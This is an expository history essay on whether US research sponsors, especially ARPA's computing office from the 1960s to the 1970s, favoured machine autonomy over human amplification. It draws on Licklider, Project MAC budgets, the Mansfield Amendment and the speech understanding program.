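# Why research funding favored machine autonomy over human amplification, and what followed

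## Autonomy, amplification and the claim about funding

Since the 1960s, funders of computing research have supported two aims, autonomy and amplification. Autonomy is a machine's ability to complete a task without a person steering each step, as a driverless truck does. Amplification, which many writers call augmentation, is the use of a machine, such as a spreadsheet program, to increase what a person can understand or do while the person keeps the initiative.

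The long-standing claim that sponsors favored autonomy is usually about ARPA, the research agency that the US Defense Department founded in 1958 and renamed DARPA in 1972. Economists now make a similar claim about the whole economy. Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) called for an end to "excess incentives for automation over augmentation", where automation means giving a machine a task that a person used to do. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is "conceptually vague, empirically undertested" and poorly supported by economic history. The complaint about vagueness has some force, and it has to be answered before anyone can compare how much funding each received.

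### Who decides

Autonomy and amplification differ in who sets the goal, who takes the next step and who judges the result. A person using a spreadsheet does all three, while a driverless truck does nearly everything except choose the destination.

Many systems fall in between, and engineers have graded them for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents, systems that plan and take many steps toward a goal with little supervision. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and bases its levels on the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

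In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent's model and tools stay the same, and only the user's role changes. An operator plans the research personally, while the agent offers search queries and summaries. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant comments on the agent's plan but cannot take over. An approver supplies passwords and signs off on consequential actions. An observer receives a finished report and has only an emergency off-switch. The agent is equally capable in all five versions, so its developers choose how autonomous it is. This matters for the history of funding because money that makes the underlying technology more capable can serve either autonomy or amplification.

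The three questions help with harder cases but leave some room for argument. Many people can use a time-shared computer at once from separate terminals. Each user types a command, reads the reply and decides what to do next, which is amplification by all three questions. But the same computer can also run a program that proves theorems unaided.

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built between 1972 and 1980, was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists. It helped physicians diagnose infectious blood diseases. Whether it amplified the physician or worked autonomously depends on which task is considered. The physician brought the case, judged the advice and kept the initiative in treating the patient, but the program did much of the diagnostic reasoning. Buyers wanted expert systems both to advise experts and to stand in for those who had left. According to the National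 Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), corporations in the 1980s wanted the systems to capture the knowledge of skilled employees who faced retirement or downsizing.

A cockpit assistant is software that monitors an aircraft and proposes actions to the pilot. A default setting can determine whether the pilot or the software takes the next step. When the software waits for the pilot to agree, the pilot takes that step, but when it acts unless the pilot objects within two seconds, the software does, even though the screen may look the same. Feng and colleagues also warn that formal approval can become "meaningless rubber stamping" when users stop paying attention.

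The answers to the three questions differ most for a coding agent supervised by one engineer. The engineer says what the program should do and reviews the finished code, but the agent chooses the steps and runs many of the tests. The engineer may well produce more, and a vendor can fairly advertise that as amplification. Under the definitions used here it is mainly autonomy, because no person steers each step, and who chooses the next step matters most when the three answers differ.

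### Bush's desk and Ashby's thermostat

The idea of a machine that amplifies the mind is older than ARPA and was ambiguous early on. Vannevar Bush, who coordinated American scientific research during the Second World War, worried that scientists could no longer find their way through one another's publications. *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945) describes the memex, an imagined desk that would hold a person's books, records and letters on microfilm. Its owner could permanently link any two items, build named trails through the material, and give a friend a copy of a trail. Bush called the device "an enlarged intimate supplement" to its owner's memory.

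Bush drew the boundary between person and machine at creativity. He thought machines could take over repetitive thought, but that there was "no mechanical substitute" for mature thought. He counted a great deal as repetitive, including applying formal logic to premises once a person had chosen the data and the method. He also noticed that demand shaped which machines got built. Manufacturers mass-produced adding machines because businesses needed arithmetic, but advanced mathematics had too few users to create a comparable market.

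The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave amplification a more exact meaning in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He defined an amplifier as a device that, given a little of something, emits a lot of it by drawing on a reservoir. A crane driver's arm, for example, controls the power that lifts the load but contributes nothing directly to the lifting. Ashby then argued that solving a problem largely consists of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, and that intelligence may amount to "power of appropriate selection", in which case a device that amplifies selection can also amplify intellect.

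Ashby gives the example of a water bath that needs 100 temperature corrections a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, or one bit, so the year requires 36,500 bits of selection. If the owner can make a thermostat with 1,000 bits' worth of design choices, those choices yield about 36 times as much selection as the owner put in. Ashby counts this as amplification, but by the test of who decides it is autonomy, because the owner sets a temperature and the thermostat makes every later correction alone. Ashby then asked whether people might build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

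Later advocates of amplification kept the person in charge. They included J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote a 1960 paper on partnership between people and computers, and Douglas Engelbart, who had read Bush's essay as a young Navy radar operator. The Computer History Museum describes the split between Engelbart and the artificial intelligence researchers as an "early fork in the road". The phrase fits their purposes better than their funding, which often came through the same offices and sometimes through the same grant.

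### One budget, two answers

Project MAC, a time-sharing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had an annual budget of $2.3 million. According to the National Research Council, it spent roughly a third of that on artificial intelligence. A historian could count the whole budget as funding for amplification, because time-sharing was the project's purpose, or split it between amplification and autonomy. Splitting it is difficult because the AI researchers also used the shared machine.

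Modern accounts have more spending categories, but the comparison still depends on how they are grouped. The US government coordinates its computing research through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program. For fiscal year 2024, NITRD (2026) lists spending of $2,237 million on artificial intelligence, $500 million on robotics and autonomous systems, and $700 million on human interaction, communication and augmentation. Augmentation therefore received 1.4 times as much as autonomy if only robotics counts as autonomy, but autonomy received almost four times as much as augmentation if AI is included.

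Neither sum is reliable. The AI heading includes research on human-AI collaboration, the robotics heading includes teams of people and robots, and agencies marked about $220 million of the augmentation money as relevant to AI. NITRD tells agencies to report each activity under the most specific heading. An autonomous system that exists only as software goes under AI, for instance, while work on the broad problem of human-machine interaction goes under augmentation even if it involves language processing. This is a sensible way to avoid double counting, but it doesn't record whether a person or a machine takes the next step.

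DARPA reported nothing under the augmentation or robotics headings in any year from 2024 to 2026. Yet HigherGov, a website that compiles government budget information, describes a DARPA budget project devoted to AI and "human-machine symbiosis". The blank augmentation entries therefore do not show that DARPA had no interest in amplification.

### Who pays, and who chooses

The Defense Department, including DARPA, accounted for about $3.6 billion of the $11.2 billion federal computing total for 2024. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had $3.0 billion, the National Science Foundation $2.0 billion and the Department of Energy $1.6 billion. NIH supplied more than half of the money under the augmentation heading, so a history that covered only military sponsors would miss much of what the government spends on helping people use computers.

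Most federal agencies fund research to serve their own missions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2025) explains. Few fund it specifically to promote autonomy or amplification. NASA gave an early grant to DENDRAL, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical data, because it expected to land spacecraft on other planets with no crew, and therefore no chemist, aboard. The program became an aid to chemists on Earth.

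Private sponsors fund research for other reasons. Companies pay for research that may improve their products or cut their costs, and investors buy shares in companies they expect to grow. Foundations can back an idea before it has a mission or a market, as the Rockefeller Foundation did when it gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched AI as a field. Corporate interest can fade quickly. IBM researchers helped start the field, but an internal company report from about 1960 argued against supporting it broadly.

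At DARPA, program managers make many of the decisions about what research to pursue. They conceive and plan research programs and define "the challenges and milestones", according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. A former manager, writing for the Computing Community Consortium, described thinking of a program on secure software, persuading DARPA to fund it, selecting the researchers and running its first half. DARPA's *Our Research* lists about 100 managers responsible for roughly 250 programs at any given time. Managers are first appointed for two years and usually serve no more than four, according to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*.

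A manager's discretion is limited. Congress sets the budget, and the agency's leaders must approve the program. The Good Science Project, a science-policy group, argues that contracting rules, notably a 1984 law on competition, reduced managers' freedom to find and develop ideas. Managers must also define success in advance. At IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, their duties include writing "rigorous test and evaluation criteria" (*Our Program Managers*). Writing these criteria gives managers some influence over which kind of machine can meet them.

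### Three versions of the claim

"Funders favored autonomy" can mean that autonomy received more money, received steadier money, or had more prestige. Any one of these can be true without the others.

To show that autonomy received more funding than amplification, a historian needs totals for both from the same sponsors and years, adjusted for inflation and classified by a single rule. The totals must include spending by companies, since those that sell word processors and spreadsheets are funding amplification even if they don't call it that. Even a large gap wouldn't show whether sponsors rejected proposals for amplification or seldom received them. Records of rejected applications would help to settle that.

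Funding is steady when individual laboratories can count on their budgets from year to year. The evidence for this is the length of contracts, the depth of cuts and how soon a group found another sponsor. One field can receive more money than another over thirty years and still suffer worse crashes. AI winters, periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply, are evidence against the idea that autonomy was the safer career.

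Professorships, prizes, new departments and seats on advisory committees are evidence of prestige, and their timing matters as much as their number. Engelbart won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, only after his laboratory had lost its research funding and passed to a private company, which was too late for the award to help him win the grants he needed.

### Five explanations

If any version of the claim is true for some period, five explanations could account for it, and more than one may be right.

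The military-demand explanation is that defense sponsors wanted weapons and vehicles that needed fewer people or exposed fewer of them to danger. When the Stanford Research Institute opened its AI center in 1966, the stated aim was to develop automatons that could gather and transmit information "in a hostile environment".

According to the measurable-results explanation, a machine working alone is easier to demonstrate, test and score than an improvement in someone's thinking. Feng and colleagues suggest that something similar affects agents today, because standard benchmarks measure how accurately an agent completes a task by itself.

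The field-building explanation is that AI specialists formed a discipline early, with laboratories, students and advisers close to the funders, while amplification researchers did so later.

The labor-saving explanation is that buyers and investors pay most for technology that replaces paid labor. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) adds competition to this explanation. In its model, each firm gains by automating regardless of what its rivals do, even though all the firms end up worse off.

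The simplest explanation is that autonomy attracted money because it performs better, or costs less, than a person with a tool. Ashby wrote in 1956 that before building a machine to do a job, a practical person compares the cost of making it with the cost of doing the job by hand.

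## ARPA pays for both, 1960–1969

J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of ARPA's computing office, thought machines might one day outdo people at most kinds of thinking, but he still gave priority to research that would help people think with machines. He was a psychologist who had advised the air-defense projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then led research groups at Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting firm. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) explained why a sponsor could expect intelligent machines and still pay for partnership with computers.

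### Five years to build, fifteen to use

Licklider's case for partnership drew on an informal record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did in the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, which meant searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. When he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he found that no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours making their results comparable, after which he could see what they meant in a few seconds. The prospect of such tedious work also influenced which problems he attempted. One person's record can't show how scientists in general spend their time, and Licklider hoped he wasn't typical, but it gave him a list of tasks to hand over to computers.

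Licklider described people as slow and error-prone, but able to process many things at once and change their plans when something unexpected happens. Computers were fast and accurate, but those of 1960 could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time, and a programmer had to foresee every alternative. In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle the rare events that no programmer had provided for. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and do the routine work between decisions. It could also attempt some diagnosis and pattern recognition, though in "a clearly secondary status".

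Licklider distinguished this kind of amplification from systems whose designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. He complained that the operators of such systems were there "more to help than to be helped". Kita (2003), in *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO*, found the same complaint in a report that Licklider gave to the Air Force in 1958. The complaint there was about SAGE, the computer network that coordinated American air defenses. Its designers had intended it to be largely automatic, and they brought in operators for tasks the computer could not manage.

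Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. By that estimate, there would be about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". Some AI researchers had a similar date in mind. According to Grudin's *AI and HCI* (2009), Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years.

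This reasoning let one sponsor pay for both aims. Human-machine partnership would be useful first, in the years before machines could work alone, and AI would be useful afterward. If AI took longer than forecast, the sponsor would get more use out of the partnership.

The two kinds of research also overlapped. Licklider observed that people usually give one another goals, whereas a programmer has to give a computer every step. He saw two ways to let people give computers goals. Researchers could write problem-solving programs that found their own steps, which was AI, or a stock of ready-made routines that a user would call up by name and combine as needed. He thought the routines were simpler and would work sooner, but researchers had "relatively neglected" them because, he said, the computers of the day could not have made much use of them. So the more autonomous approach was already attracting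 more effort before ARPA had a computing office, for a reason that had little to do with what sponsors wanted.

Licklider's argument had a weakness as a defense of amplification. To avoid a quarrel with AI enthusiasts, he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Anyone who believed that future was near could accept all his reasoning and still conclude that human-machine partnership deserved little money.

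In 1961 Licklider had to compete for funds from the Air Force, which was considering three approaches to its future systems: AI, symbiosis, and bionics (designs borrowed from living things). He drafted a report for its scientific advisers that recommended funding both AI and symbiosis, partly because there were "intelligent and dedicated young research workers" ready to start. Kita takes this to mean the AI founders John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and others who had helped Licklider at BBN. Licklider, the leading advocate of amplification, was therefore also one of the AI researchers' best advocates.

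### An office for command and control

ARPA came to computing through a request from the Pentagon's research directorate, which asked the agency in June 1961 to improve command and control, the means by which commanders gather information and direct their forces. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an advisory body, studied the problem for ARPA and reported that November. Its analysts considered an automated system the ultimate goal but judged that people must for now remain "the dominant information processing elements". They recommended research on languages for communication between machines and users, and basic research on pattern perception, learning, problem solving and decision making. The military's request had therefore led to proposals for research on both autonomy and amplification before ARPA's new office had a director.

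The Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) opened in 1962 under Licklider, who also managed ARPA's behavioral science work. Computing and behavioral science shared an office until 1964, according to SNAC's *United States. Department of Defense. Information Processing Techniques Office*, an entry in an archival directory. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an unsigned online history, puts their combined budget at about $11 million, so computing alone had less.

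IPTO's budget then grew. *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (Norberg, 1989) cites congressional records of an $18 million appropriation for 1967. Roberts, who joined ARPA at the end of 1966 and later directed IPTO, remembered $16 million. Either figure is about 6 to 7 percent of ARPA's total budget, which Roberts put at around $250 million a year.

Licklider had a military case for amplification as well as for AI. In his 1960 paper he wrote that a military commander might have ten minutes to make a critical decision, and could not spend a day formulating the problem, another with a programmer and a week waiting for a printout. Business moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences, so he thought a company president would want a close partnership with a computer only as a hobby.

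Accounts differ on how much Licklider promised the military from AI. The National Research Council reports that in 1964 he called AI a key to advanced command-and-control systems. Kita reads the same 1964 paper as more cautious, and quotes a passage in which Licklider wrote only that AI would "come to grips with some of the problems" basic to command. The quotation favors Kita's reading, because in it Licklider argued that AI researchers were working on relevant problems but did not promise an automated command post.

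His own priority was time-sharing, which the 1961 study had not mentioned. Large computers then cost too much to sit idle while one person thought, and time-sharing let many users share the cost.

The choice of time-sharing hindered other work on amplification. Wesley Clark, who designed advanced computers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, objected that time-sharing could not support the intensive use of displays. Licklider acknowledged in 1962 that cost mattered less in critical military systems, where the need for interaction was greater. Kita concludes that Licklider wanted time-sharing partly to save money but mainly as the basis for a network of "thinking centers", in which many people would share information and programs. When he funded Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), he asked it to use a time-shared machine in Santa Monica instead of a local computer,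 and Engelbart later described the first year as very unproductive.

In 1963 IPTO was funding nine organizations. Eight had some connection to time-sharing, and four received money for AI: MIT, Carnegie, Stanford and the System Development Corporation, a defense contractor. All four were also working on time-sharing. By number of organizations, IPTO under Licklider leaned toward amplification, but this is a weak measure because it gives a small contract the same weight as a large one.

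### Sutherland and Taylor

Ivan Sutherland succeeded Licklider in 1964. He had already built Sketchpad, one of the most admired tools for amplification, which let a person draw on a computer's screen with a light pen. As director, he made computer graphics a lasting part of IPTO's research and supported a new graphics center at the University of Utah.

Yet Sutherland predicted that, in the distant future, interest in people and machines working together would give way to interest in computers that sense the world and act on it directly. Some people had proposed a laboratory where mathematicians would prove theorems with a computer's help. Sutherland said it would be useless if AI researchers built a machine that proved new theorems by itself.

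DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office* describes the office's investments as following Licklider's vision. That description fits the spending better than it fits the directors' beliefs, which were evidently a poor guide to what they funded next. Sutherland drew the conclusion that Licklider's concession had left open, but he kept funding graphics because he knew the field and military commanders needed better displays, whatever computers might do decades later.

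Robert Taylor took over in 1966 and defended time-sharing as its disadvantages were starting to be debated publicly. Several of the large systems IPTO had sponsored were unwieldy, and simpler commercial ones were appearing. Taylor argued that each user of a shared machine got more storage and computing power than he could afford alone. Another benefit, he said, was that people who shared a computer formed a community and communicated through it. To connect such communities, he started the project that became the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and recruited Roberts to run it.

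Judging by results, IPTO was a major funder of both human amplification and machine autonomy. Norberg (1997), in *DARPA's IPTO had Formidable Reputation*, lists four features that computers gained after the 1960s: interactive use, networking, graphics and more sophisticated "intelligent" systems. IPTO's contractors developed much of all four. The first three mainly help people work. Norberg also says that AI research "virtually owes its progress" to IPTO.

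### The AI laboratories

AI research was small before IPTO. When McCarthy and Minsky started their project at MIT in 1957, a military-funded electronics laboratory gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return they agreed to supervise some of the laboratory's six graduate students in mathematics. At Carnegie's business school, Simon and Allen Newell worked on programs that imitated human problem solving. The Air Force and the Navy provided most of their money.

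IPTO replaced these arrangements with large, broad grants to a few institutions. MIT and Carnegie were the first centers. Stanford became the third after McCarthy moved there in 1963, and a 1965 funding increase paid for better computers and five major team projects. At Carnegie, AI research moved from the business school to a separate computer science department. According to the National Research Council, Newell later wrote that nothing like this support had been in "our wildest imaginings".

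The best-known product of SRI's AI center, which Charles Rosen led, was Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera. It could find its way through a set of rooms and push boxes around. A person gave Shakey a goal, such as moving a box to another place, and the software worked out how to reach it. STRIPS, the planning program SRI developed for the robot, stored what had to be true before the robot could take each action and what would change afterward. The program searched for a sequence of actions that led from the current situation to the goal.

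Shakey is the clearest example of autonomy among these projects, because the machine chose the steps as well as carrying them out. It also fits the military-demand explanation better than theorem proving or chess does, given the center's interest in hostile environments. But much of the research Shakey required, on planning, language and vision, had uses well beyond robots. Elsewhere at SRI, Engelbart's group was using ARPA money to build tools for people.

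### Dividing Project MAC

Project MAC shows how much any judgment about whether ARPA favored autonomy or amplification in the 1960s depends on how projects are classified. The name had two official meanings, "Multiple Access Computer" and "Machine-Aided Cognition". In *Strategic Computing*, Roland (2002) equates multiple access with time-sharing and machine-aided cognition with AI. But "machine-aided cognition" could equally describe a person thinking with a computer's help, which is amplification.

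It is also unclear how much of the money went to AI. The Council estimates about a third of the $2.3 million a year, but Grudin uses the project's whole budget to illustrate the "extraordinary support" for AI. He gives that budget in 2009 dollars, as $14 million for 1963 and more than $20 million a year in the late 1960s. Consumer prices rose about sevenfold between 1963 and 2009, so his first figure is about $2 million in 1963 dollars, which is close to the Council's total and far above its estimate for AI.

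| Way of counting $2.3 million a year | Autonomy | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| By main purpose (time-sharing) | $0 | $2.3 million |
| By activity, using the National Research Council's one-third share for AI | about $0.8 million | about $1.5 million |
| As AI support, following Grudin | $2.3 million | $0 |

Project MAC spent twice as much on amplification as on autonomy if its spending is counted by activity, but Grudin counts all of it as autonomy. If the project still cost $2.3 million in 1967, moving the disputed $1.5 million from amplification to autonomy would change the gap between the two in IPTO's total by about $3 million, a sixth of that year's appropriation. The effect would be larger if the project had grown by then, as Grudin's later figure implies. The same problem arises at the other institutions that received money for both AI and time-sharing.

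Counting by activity is the most defensible of the three methods because it follows what the researchers were doing. It is still only approximate, since part of the $1.5 million paid for computer time that AI researchers used and, conversely, IPTO's idea of AI included graphics and drawing tablets. AI money also produced tools for people. McCarthy designed the programming language LISP for symbolic reasoning, and it later became the scripting language of AutoCAD, a drawing program for engineers and architects.

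IPTO did not divide its budget by subject in the 1960s. Roberts told Norberg that when he arrived "there were no sections really", only a collection of projects. He remembered a group of time-sharing projects, graphics at Lincoln Laboratory, Engelbart's work on interactive writing, and ILLIAC IV, a very large parallel computer. Roberts created the sections because Congress was more willing to fund something it could recognize. According to KubeDojo, the program tables for fiscal year 1971 have separate headings for intelligent systems, speech understanding and computer networks.

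For most of the decade, no official total for AI funding exists to compare with one for amplification. The partial evidence comes from the nine organizations of 1963, the division of Project MAC and Roberts's memory of the portfolio. It suggests that IPTO spent at least as much on amplification as on autonomy.

### Money without questions

AI's advantage in the 1960s was the financial independence that center funding gave its researchers within their departments. A laboratory with its own sponsor did not depend on colleagues who might doubt that AI was a real subject. Roland counts eight "centers of excellence" that IPTO supported at universities, at least three of them on generous three-year contracts. Project MAC was especially secure. Roberts found that Licklider had paid for it three years ahead, so Roberts could give it nothing for two years, spend the money on new projects and still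 keep it running.

The centers also trained students. For the first 10 to 15 years, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could use their grants essentially without regard to immediate applications. A student who began with language could move on to vision or planning without leaving the field, and the National Research Council considers AI "ideally suited to graduate education" for this reason. Enrollment grew rapidly, and graduates could staff other laboratories and train their own students.

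IPTO asked for little in return. Newell recalled that Carnegie told ARPA its plans only "in sort of general terms" and then did what it thought right. This freedom had some limits. According to KubeDojo, IPTO refused McCarthy a separate time-sharing system for Stanford and instead paid for a version of LISP on a machine that several groups could use. But the refusal concerned expensive equipment, and McCarthy could still choose his research problems.

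The approval of Project MAC shows how close the researchers were to their sponsor. Licklider helped Robert Fano, a former MIT colleague, develop the proposal. He then apparently reviewed it without outside advice and sent it to ARPA's director for approval. He later returned to MIT and directed the project. Roland notes that few computer researchers complained about such arrangements, though critics of the system argue that it deprived other universities of funding and excluded ideas that the favored centers did not share.

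This is good evidence for the field-building explanation, but the benefits did not go to AI alone. Licklider was an insider who championed amplification, and Project MAC's main purpose was time-sharing. Computer graphics also gained a center, students and what Norberg calls "a vital professional community". Psychologists who studied how people work with machines had a professional society, and Licklider was its president in 1961. Unlike AI, however, amplification had no single academic subject. Its researchers were divided among graphics, operating systems, networks and engineering psychology.

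Success may also have weakened amplification's claim on research money. By 1965 most computer manufacturers had announced time-sharing systems. Once Roberts was in charge of spending, he wanted projects two or three years beyond anything industry would fund. He told MIT to stop using ARPA's money for compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, because he expected another one to bring at most a 10 percent improvement. That rule left working tools to industry, while AI still had most of its problems to solve.

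The other explanations fit these years less well. AI did not earn its support by outperforming people with tools. In 1960 Licklider judged that programs that found their own way to a goal had achieved only "demonstration in principle". Easily scored results don't explain the funding either. IPTO asked Carnegie for little accounting, and the Pentagon budgeted all of the office's funding in the 1960s as basic research.

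## The demand for military usefulness, 1969–1977

In the 1960s IPTO's contractors rarely had to explain what their research would do for the armed forces. The Vietnam War made that freedom hard to defend. Many Americans had come to distrust the military's influence over universities, and in November 1969 Congress adopted a restriction that Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, had championed.

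### The Mansfield Amendment

The amendment, section 203 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), barred the Defense Department from spending that year's money on any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Neither Congress nor the Pentagon defined "direct and apparent". The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the results the next year. According to GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, a defense official argued against having specific criteria, so each service worked out its own. The Navy stopped funding research on preventing tooth decay because most sailors served only a short time. The Army, Navy and Air Force disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. About half of the 434 had money from the 1970 budget, totaling $8.8 million,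 or 2 percent of the research funds available.

ARPA judged all 403 of its projects relevant. Its director told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project for military significance in late 1967 and early 1968. GAO thought ARPA had interpreted the law more broadly than the services had, and questioned several of its behavioral science projects. The largest was a plan to spend nearly $9.6 million on computer tools that would let behavioral scientists retrieve data, run statistical analyses, and build and test models. In 1960, Licklider had wanted computers to do much the same for scientists. GAO objected that the tools would serve civilian as well as military research, and that the National Science Foundation (NSF) was therefore a more suitable sponsor.

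This was a difficulty for amplification because a tool that helps people think about many subjects is hard to justify by one specific military function. But the same objection applied to much of AI, including programs that proved theorems, and some members of Congress questioned research on chess and checkers. GAO discussed only ARPA's behavioral science projects, so its findings can't show which aim the amendment threatened more.

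The strict rule lasted one budget year. In October 1970, the U.S. Congress replaced it with a weaker one in *Public Law 91-441*, which required only that a project have a "potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the secretary of defense. The same law called for the NSF to provide a larger share of federal support for basic research.

Historians often treat the amendment as the turning point for military science. The National Research Council connects it with a swift decline in some of the military's basic research and with the transfer of several computer science programs to the NSF. But an Air Force assistant secretary told *Physics Today* at the time that a budget shortage had caused the cuts, and that the Air Force had used section 203 mainly to decide where to make them (*Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, 1970). GAO's 2 percent figure fits the Air Force's account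 better, though it understates what the projects would have cost in later years. For ARPA, the clearest effect was on paperwork. From January 1970, every request for a new or extended project had to describe the project's connection to a specific military function.

### A budget line for AI

After Roberts became IPTO's director in 1969, he created new sections in its budget, including a formal AI program with its own subprograms. Once AI had its own budget line, instead of a share of larger projects such as Project MAC, he had to justify it to the Pentagon, the administration and Congress, and he asked the laboratories for more interim reports and more tangible results. Researchers began to feel constrained, and the National Research Council thinks they were, to some extent.

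Roberts took a relaxed view of the Mansfield Amendment. He told Norberg that he kept basic research at about its existing level and put most of the growth into applied research, for which the amendment had made more money available. He admitted that some of the change "turned into presentation", because he described AI and speech research in more military terms. He also moved projects between the basic and applied categories according to what Congress would support. A shift from basic to applied research in ARPA's accounts is therefore weak evidence that the work in laboratories changed.

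IPTO as a whole was growing. According to congressional records, its appropriation had reached about $28 million by 1971, $10 million more than in 1967. Roberts remembered a budget of about $50 million by the time he left in 1973 and suspected that the records omitted a category. He recalled ARPA's budget as roughly constant, so by either account IPTO's share of it grew.

### The speech program

Roberts's largest new commitment to AI was Speech Understanding Research, which began in 1971. He promised $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow it with a second five-year program. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. The committee's chairman, J.R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had published a letter in 1969 attacking the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who thought a machine could follow continuous speech.

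Roberts first asked a group of specialists whether they could build a system within three years that understood 10,000 words from any speaker, in real time and with background noise. They said no. Bill Woods of BBN, one of the contractors, recalled the exchange in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). The specialists, who included Allen Newell and Licklider, proposed a less ambitious five-year goal of a system that would work in a quiet room and on a restricted subject. They also set a limit on semantic errors, in which the system gets the meaning of a sentence wrong, so a system could mishear a minor word and still pass.

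Five main groups took part: Carnegie Mellon University, BBN, SRI, the System Development Corporation and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, first demonstrated in September 1976, came closest to the goals set in 1971. Raj Reddy compared its performance with those goals in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

| | Roberts's first request | Target set in 1971 | HARPY in 1976 |
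|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 10,000 words | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Speakers | anyone | a limited number | men and women, using sound templates fitted to the speaker |
| Semantic errors | not stated | under 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Time to build | 3 years | 5 years | 5 years |

HARPY also needed only about a tenth of the computing the specialists had allowed. Its designers put every sentence the system could accept, with the possible pronunciations, into one large network of sounds. As someone spoke, the program compared the sounds with paths through the network. At each step it kept the best path and any others that matched nearly as well, and dropped the rest, so the number of possibilities stayed manageable.

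In exchange for that efficiency, HARPY could recognize only sentences that fitted its predefined language. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, was more flexible. It had separate modules for sounds, words and grammar, which wrote hypotheses to a shared store of data. With the same vocabulary and simple grammar as HARPY, it made semantic errors in 16 percent of sentences, and it ran 2 to 20 times slower.

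Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, called the program one of AI's few five-year predictions to come true on time and within budget. Some researchers, including managers at ARPA, concluded that it had missed its objectives. ARPA and its contractors had not settled the details of the tests at the start, and they argued over how the tests were run. The system that SRI and the System Development Corporation built together was never tested. ARPA ended the program without paying for the second five years.

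The argument over testing can't fully explain why the program ended. In November 1975, ten months before the HARPY demonstration, Major Carlstrom of IPTO told the contractors that funding was under great strain and the program would end in another year. He wanted the research to continue but doubted that ARPA could pay for it at the same level. Licklider later said that the program had met its main objectives but "that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced a conspicuously good device to show people.

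Speech understanding also shows how poorly the AI budget line matched the division between autonomy and amplification. The computer had to interpret a sentence without help, but contractors promoted the research as a better way for people to use computers. Woods told the workshop about an experiment in which pairs of people solved problems together using different means of communication. The slowest method that included speech was faster than the fastest one that relied on writing or typing. ARPA could have treated its speech program as a form of amplification and measured how well people worked with it, but its targets measured only how well the machine recognized what they said.

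### The Easter message

Licklider had returned to run IPTO by the time George Heilmeier, an engineer and former research manager at the electronics company RCA, became ARPA's director. Over several days around Easter 1975, Licklider wrote a long, worried email to the leaders of the AI laboratories, including John McCarthy, Newell, Patrick Winston of MIT and Nils Nilsson of SRI. His "Easter message" (1975) is a rare record of a funding decision written by a participant who did not yet know the outcome.

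Licklider complained that ARPA's leaders were coming to value research only if it addressed a specific military problem and had a military "buyer" waiting for it. He also wanted ARPA to help the armed forces, but he thought it would do so best by developing new methods, such as time-sharing, the ARPANET and LISP. Heilmeier wanted to know who in the Defense Department needed a technology and would pay for it now.

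AI was an obvious target. ARPA had supported basic AI research for more than ten years and had spent over $50 million on it. When a new director asked what national defense had gained, most people answered "I don't know" or "nothing". IPTO's staff replied that AI had produced basic programming techniques and much of time-sharing, as well as programs such as DENDRAL and MYCIN that performed as well as human experts. Licklider didn't think this persuaded anyone. He wrote that defense administrators were really asking "where are the intelligent weapon systems?"

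That phrase is Licklider's interpretation, not a quoted request. He thought the same officials would understand the value of intelligent support systems, but that weapons dominated their thinking. Yet by his account, the department spent more on operations and maintenance than on personnel, and more on personnel than on buying equipment.

Heilmeier's own priorities were less dramatic. Licklider listed six things that the director wanted from IPTO:

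- computers that could read Morse code through noise and other signals
- computers that could pick out key words in a stream of speech
- speech-understanding systems, if the military had a clear use for them
- a solution to the department's problems with software
- a real contribution to command and control
- help with sonar

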